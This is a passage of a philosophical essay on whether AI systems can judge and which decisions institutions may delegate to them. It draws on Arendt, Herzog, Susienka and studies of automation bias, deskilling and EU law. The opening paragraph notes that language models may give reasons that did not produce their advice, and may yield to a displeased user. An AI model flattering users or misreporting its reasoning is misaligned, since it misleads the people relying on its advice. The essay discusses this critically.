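The doctor can at least ask a language model why it recommended accepting the refusal, dispute its answer and get a reply. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the advice, and training on human ratings makes models inclined to agree with whoever is asking. A model that changes its answer whenever the doctor seems displeased isn't giving an account of its advice. To give one, it would have to abandon the advice when she raised a good objection and defend it when she raised a bad one. Researchers can test for that, and nothing in principle seems to prevent a machine from passing.

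In Athens, answering for something could mean facing punishment as well as giving reasons. Officials were examined when they left office and could be fined if they had behaved badly. A hospital can withdraw a program and the program's developers can retrain it, which may protect later patients, but the program doesn't seem to lose anything that matters to it.

Companies complicate this argument because a court can hold a company to account even though it has no feelings. The company has money and contracts, and its employees want to keep both. Neuman notes that societies regulate corporations because their objectives can conflict with public welfare, and thinks that AI agents may need institutional constraints for a similar reason, even if they have no rights. The law could presumably require a fund to pay for the harm a program does. The fund would compensate the patient's family, but they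 would still need a person if they wanted somebody to be sorry.

Arendt also thought that people can live together despite an uncertain future because they make and keep promises. The doctor who accepts the man's refusal can promise to visit him in the morning. A program with access to her calendar could make sure that someone came. But if the hospital replaced the program overnight and nobody came, the man would rightly blame the hospital.

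At present, then, people have to answer for the program's advice. The doctor can answer for following the advice, the hospital for installing the program, and the developer for training it. But it may be that none of them can explain why it advised accepting this particular refusal, since the advice may not repeat a judgement that any person made. Neuman holds that a model can't make an arrangement legitimate just by recommending it, because authority requires accountable institutions and the participation of the people affected.

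The size of the obstacle depends on what Arendt meant by answering for a judgement. If she meant explaining how one came to an opinion, which is how she describes the Greek practice, the obstacle lies in how machines are currently designed. If the judge must also be someone whom others can meaningfully reproach, at least those machines that have nothing to lose could not meet the condition even in principle.

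### Conditions made for people

Anyone who hopes to build a judging machine may suspect that these conditions are drawn so that only humans can pass. If a machine meets a testable version of them, by revising its draft or giving its reasons, a sceptic can always demand one that requires painful memories or a mortal body. Yet many people fail even the easier versions. The tired doctor who follows the protocol without thinking about the dead friend doesn't consider anyone's standpoint. Arendt thought John McNaughton, who wrote some of the memos about Vietnam, was unusually intelligent, but he never considered what his proposed "diversions" would do to the world. If people count as able to judge because of an ability they rarely use, machines seem to deserve the same lenient standard.

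Arendt used her account to criticise people, not to exclude machines. Nearly all her examples of failure are human, so being human isn't enough to meet her conditions. Failing to judge is also different from being unable to judge. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense most closely associated with the problem-solvers, commissioned the study that became the Pentagon Papers. Some of its 36 authors had helped to make or carry out the policies they were examining, and one of them, Daniel Ellsberg, gave it to the press. So people who had taken part in the calculating could later examine it critically without being retrained. A machine would earn similar credit if, for good reasons and without retraining, it rejected a way of working it had long followed.

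The suspicion is justified when no possible behaviour would count in a machine's favour. Someone who dismisses a machine's reasons and second thoughts merely because a machine produced them has assumed that only humans judge. To avoid this, the sceptic has to explain what feeling or mortality contributes to judging. Arendt's explanation for the inner dialogue is that some people were stopped by the thought of having to live with themselves afterwards, when their principles would not have stopped them. The claim that only a being whose body can fall ill can take up a sick man's standpoint is partly testable. If it is true, machines should misjudge frightened patients in ways that experienced doctors don't, even with the same information.

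## Which decisions can be given to machines

A hospital that buys an advisory program has to decide what to let it do before philosophers agree on whether machines judge. In *Old Facts, New Beginnings*, the philosopher Lisa Herzog (2021) uses Arendt's work to ask which decisions suit algorithms. She sets bias and discrimination aside because she thinks some decisions should stay with people even if programmers solved those problems.

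Besides judgement, Herzog takes up Arendt's ideas of plurality and natality. Plurality means that people are equals yet all different. Arendt distinguished what a person is, such as a 58-year-old plumber with an infection, from who he is, which others learn from what he says and does. Natality is the human ability to begin something new. Arendt named it after birth because every newborn is someone who has never existed before and may do what nobody expects.

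Herzog speaks of "Arendtian practices" where people meet as equals, exchange opinions and sometimes decide on something new. Arendt looked for these mainly in politics, but Herzog also finds them among colleagues, neighbours and parents with children at the same school.

Book lovers who meet by chance in a shop may argue about a bestseller, persuade one another to read something unfamiliar and end up founding a club. A program that recommends books compares a customer's age, sex, location and past purchases with those of other customers. More data would make the comparison finer, but Herzog says the program would still treat the customer only as a member of the categories it records. Plurality also requires people to be open with one another. A rejected applicant can ask a manager what the company was looking for, but a company that uses a hiring program may keep the criteria secret or not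 fully understand them.

Algorithms also assume that patterns in old data will continue. If graduates of one university did well at a firm, its hiring program will favour later graduates of that university. Herzog's example of a new beginning is the change in how drug addiction was treated, when reformers stopped seeing it as a purely medical problem and looked at how addicts lived. She says no program could have started this change, which took political struggle.

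As for judgement, Herzog thinks algorithms may find new means but can't find new ends. IBM's recipe program, Chef Watson, combined flavours in unfamiliar ways, but it couldn't realise that the guests were unhappy and would rather order pizza and talk. People also can't "woo" a program's agreement, so if they want a different result, they have to guess which inputs would produce it.

### Herzog's tests

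These contrasts give an institution three questions to ask before it hands over a decision:

1. Do existing categories fit the people concerned, or does somebody have to find out what is distinctive about each of them?
2. Is it right to continue the present pattern?
3. Is the goal settled, and is it clear what would count as success?

On the ward, checking a dose against the patient's weight and kidney function passes easily, because everyone wants a safe dose and the categories are measurements. The refusal does badly on all three questions. "Mistaken" and "frightened" may not fit a man who is being loyal to his dead friend. If the hospital usually gives up after one conversation, that habit may be what needs to change. And the doctor is unsure whether her goal should be to save him or leave him alone.

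Herzog thinks other considerations, such as the need for speed in an emergency, can outweigh these. She also considers the alternative to a machine, since an official with discretion may use it for private gain. She often prefers to have a varied group of people discuss the case face to face. This is good advice for a hospital ethics committee but less useful to a doctor who has to decide alone at night.

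Herzog also worries about the combined effect of many small decisions to automate. Suppose a team of welfare officials meets every day to share out cases, and a program takes over that task. The program may do it well, but the meeting also let the officials ask whether they were pursuing the right goals. Each such change looks harmless, but together they could leave people with few places to reason as equals. Herzog expects executives to keep their meetings, while workers lower down and people who depend on public services lose theirs. She offers little direct evidence for this prediction, but it doesn't depend on any limit to what machines can do.

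### What language models change

Language models have weakened the parts of Herzog's argument that do depend on such limits. In 2021 she wrote that AI's achievements were all highly specific to one domain, so a system couldn't recognise a decision that cut across several. A current chatbot can deal with antibiotics, grief and dinner in one conversation. If a host mentioned that her guests had just separated, the chatbot might well suggest dropping the recipe. Nobody has to set its categories beforehand, and the doctor can argue with it, although it may give in when it shouldn't.

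Language models only partly weaken the premise about the past. A model can suggest a goal that nobody on the ward had considered, but a beginning in Arendt's sense also needs other people to take the suggestion up. The welfare officials would still lose their meeting, however good the program was. Language models may increase this danger, because institutions can now automate open-ended decisions that older software couldn't handle. Herzog's tests are therefore now less reliable for identifying what machines can't do, but they are more useful for asking what people give up when they hand decisions to machines.

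### Rules and standards

Herzog takes a related test from the American law professor Danielle Citron, who distinguishes rules from standards. A rule fixes the outcome in advance, such as a fine for anyone who drives faster than 50 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves an official to decide what it requires in each case. Standards are less predictable than rules but can be fitted better to individual cases. Citron concluded in 2008 that "decisions best addressed with standards should not be automated", because programs followed rules.

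A language model can apply "reasonable care" to a written description, so Citron's reason no longer holds as it stands. A better reason now is that a model's answer may change with the wording of the description. If the outcome depends on how a clerk phrased the file, the claimant gets neither the predictability of a rule nor the fit to the individual case that a standard allows.

Legislators can also remove judgement without a computer. Barry Schwartz and Kenneth Sharpe describe how Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge, sentenced a man to less than a year for a robbery with a toy gun. The man had lost his job and panicked about feeding his family, and Forer let him work during the day and return to jail at night. The prosecution appealed because the law set a longer minimum sentence. A higher court made Forer impose it, and she left the bench.

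### Who should bear the weight

Suppose a machine could apply standards as well as Forer did. Semler argued in earlier work that a machine without feelings could be a moral agent, but in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025) she denies that people should therefore be indifferent between such a machine and an equally competent human. Her reason is that humans matter morally in their own right and feel emotions, while the machine would have at most something that functions like emotion. She thinks these differences are relevant when a decision is part of a relationship, and for some forms of responsibility. She doesn't argue that humans decide better or that their species deserves preference.

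A hospital patient may want to hear from the doctor who has looked after him all week and will be sorry if he dies, but he has no similar reason to care who checked his dose.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), makes a stronger claim about dignity. She starts from what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are owed simply as moral agents. Her argument runs:

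1. Doctors and judges have particular duties to the people whose cases they decide.
2. In high-stakes cases, respect for those people requires someone who appreciates what the decision will mean for this person's life and takes responsibility for making it.
3. Present AI systems can't take up responsibility in this way, and a person who only reports their output doesn't do so either.
4. So handing over such a decision fails to respect the person concerned, even if the decision is correct.

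She adds that people who keep handing decisions to machines damage their own dignity, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. She concludes that there is a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which cases those are.

One of Susienka's supporting arguments is weak. Susienka says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities, and that people deserve a judgement about themselves and not a report on others like them. But if nine in ten patients with the same condition die without a drug, the doctor knows something important about her own patient and would wrong him by ignoring it. Susienka doesn't need this premise, because a doctor can use statistics and still take responsibility for what she does with them.

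A more serious difficulty is that human decisions often fail her test. A tired doctor who follows the protocol bears no more of the weight of the decision than a clerk reading from a screen, so a right to a human decision gives the patient only a chance of recognition. Susienka also accepts that people the courts have long treated unfairly might prefer a machine, and doesn't want to stop them. That suggests a right that the affected person can waive, which is easier to defend than a general ban on automated decisions.

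### The case for handing decisions over

Some people have good reason to waive judgement by a human. "Refugee Roulette", a 2007 study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

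A more famous example rests on weaker evidence. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli judges granted about 65 per cent of parole requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that the rate recovered after each food break. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last in a session, so hunger may explain much less of the pattern than journalists claimed.

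Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm that predicted who would fail to appear in court. In their simulation, published in 2018, the algorithm could either reduce failures to appear by up to about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42 per cent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. These are large gains, but the study measured success by a legally defined outcome, so it is evidence for delegation where Herzog would already allow it. Humans still had to choose which outcomes mattered and which measure of fairness to use.

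Delay and lack of access also harm people. American immigration courts had more than 3.5 million pending cases at the end of 2024. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that about 4.5 billion people lacked full access to essential health services in 2021. A sick person who can't reach a doctor may get no advice except a program's. Susienka accepts that automation may sometimes be better than delay, but warns that automation reduces the incentive to train and hire people.

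Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reply to the argument from consistency that making the same choice every time is a public good only if the choice is right. One program would end the lottery in Miami, but it could do so by wrongly refusing everyone. This warning is fair, but it doesn't make the lottery acceptable. Anyone who wants to keep human judges has to say how they would reduce the gap between them, perhaps with panels or second opinions.

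### Whether a human reviewer restores judgement

Many institutions have a machine recommend and a person approve, to get the advantages of both. This works only if the person would notice a bad recommendation. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust automated systems too much.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Experience helped a good deal, but experts still followed some bad suggestions. Adding a colleague may not help. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that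 the automated aid had failed to flag.

Sometimes there is hardly any review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, using a system that let them sign off in batches. Cigna disputed this account. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such reviewers may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

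Other reviewers do better. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. They could consult other information about the family, and some had years of experience with such calls. A reviewer on the ward would likewise need to talk to the patient, because someone who saw only the program's summary could check little of its content.

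### Skills that fade

Reviewers also need experience of making such decisions themselves. If practical wisdom comes from experience, machines that take the practice away may cause what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. She may become less able to notice what has been left out of a contract for strategic reasons, and each round of delegation then weakens the oversight of the next. Eventually, a company might still follow a procedure in which a reviewer signs every file, although nobody there could have made the decision unaided.

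The best evidence for such a loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, the figure for examinations done without the AI was 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall, and spotting a growth is different from understanding a frightened man. But moral perception also seems to need practice, and doctors would get less immediate feedback if theirs declined, because no later scan would show that they should have had a conversation.

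Hospitals could guard against this by having doctors decide some cases before seeing the program's advice, much as pilots practise flying by hand. They could also use the hours that automation saves on paperwork for talking to patients. Herzog accepts that algorithms might free this time, but hospitals would have to keep it for patients rather than cut it to save money.

### What the law requires

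In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if the person explicitly consents, if they are necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. According to the World Economic Forum, regulators don't accept a token human review as a way round the rule. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

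Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a designated person be able to oversee, question and override the output of a high-risk system, as the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) explains. This duty doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Verfassungsblog (2025) reports the worry that such oversight may become "an empty shell" when people monitor systems they don't fully understand or control.

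Courts are an interesting test of human oversight because judges have more authority than most reviewers to overrule a recommendation. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) examines what happens if courts assign oversight of these systems to the judges who use them, given those judges' particular skills, motives and biases. A judge with many cases would then be checking a tool she relies on to get through them.

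California's lawmakers have concentrated on employment. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and legislators revived the idea in 2026. Malaysia's proposed right to human review would require a reviewer with the authority and competence to overrule the system. Such laws can ensure that someone has the power to judge, but it is much harder to ensure that that person uses it.

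### Moral agents, limited domains or aids

Researchers in machine ethics disagree about what to build. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog works among vulnerable people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and tells the operator when the caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that if a machine might hurt someone, engineers should make it safe, just as they put guards on lawnmowers.

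One of their examples can also be used to argue against the simple safety devices they prefer. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but a built-in breath test stops the engine from starting. They use this to show how hard it is for a machine to know what is right. But the lock is one of those simple devices, and it traps her because it cannot take her danger into account. Removing the lock would solve this, and so would a device that could recognise an emergency.

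Part of the disagreement is over the definition of an artificial moral agent. In a joint reply, the machine ethicists Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) include machines designed merely to avoid unethical consequences. The safe robots that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend would already qualify under that definition.

Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argued in 2020 that which decisions can be given to machines depends on the context. *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) presents their view with the example of a driverless car that must brake before any human could react. Sison and Redín answer that people chose to put such cars on the road and could choose otherwise. They also deny that a system is a moral agent when it selects the means to a goal set by others. Even if they are right, the example supports delegation in limited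 domains, as Graff's exception for public morality does. Engineers and the public can argue about braking for months beforehand, and the car only has to carry out their decision.

A moratorium would also be hard to apply to general chatbots, because people ask them about divorce, dying parents and refused treatment whether or not the seller advertises moral advice. Refusing to discuss these subjects would affect users too. Developers therefore have to make models handle moral considerations somehow, even if the models have no authority to decide.

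A third group of designs is meant to help people judge. Iannuccilli, in *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI* (2025), describes a protocol in which a system presents arguments for several conflicting answers and leaves the choice to the user. "Judicial" refers to this method and not specifically to courts. In Iannuccilli's mock-up, a hospital has too few intensive-care beds. Users first write down their own thoughts, then see three options and the consequences of each. They have to explain their choice, wait for a timer to run out and check whether they have merely followed the machine.

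This suits the doctor on the ward better than a score or a verdict. She would write down why she thinks the man is refusing, and the program would make the best case for pressing him and for accepting his refusal. It might also suggest asking him how his friend died. But Iannuccilli reports no test with users, and a doctor in a hurry could fill in the boxes as thoughtlessly as she might any other form.

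Some evidence supports the general approach. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice, than when it only explained its recommendation. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced their reliance most, so a hospital that lets its staff choose the most convenient program may end up with one that encourages them to defer to it.
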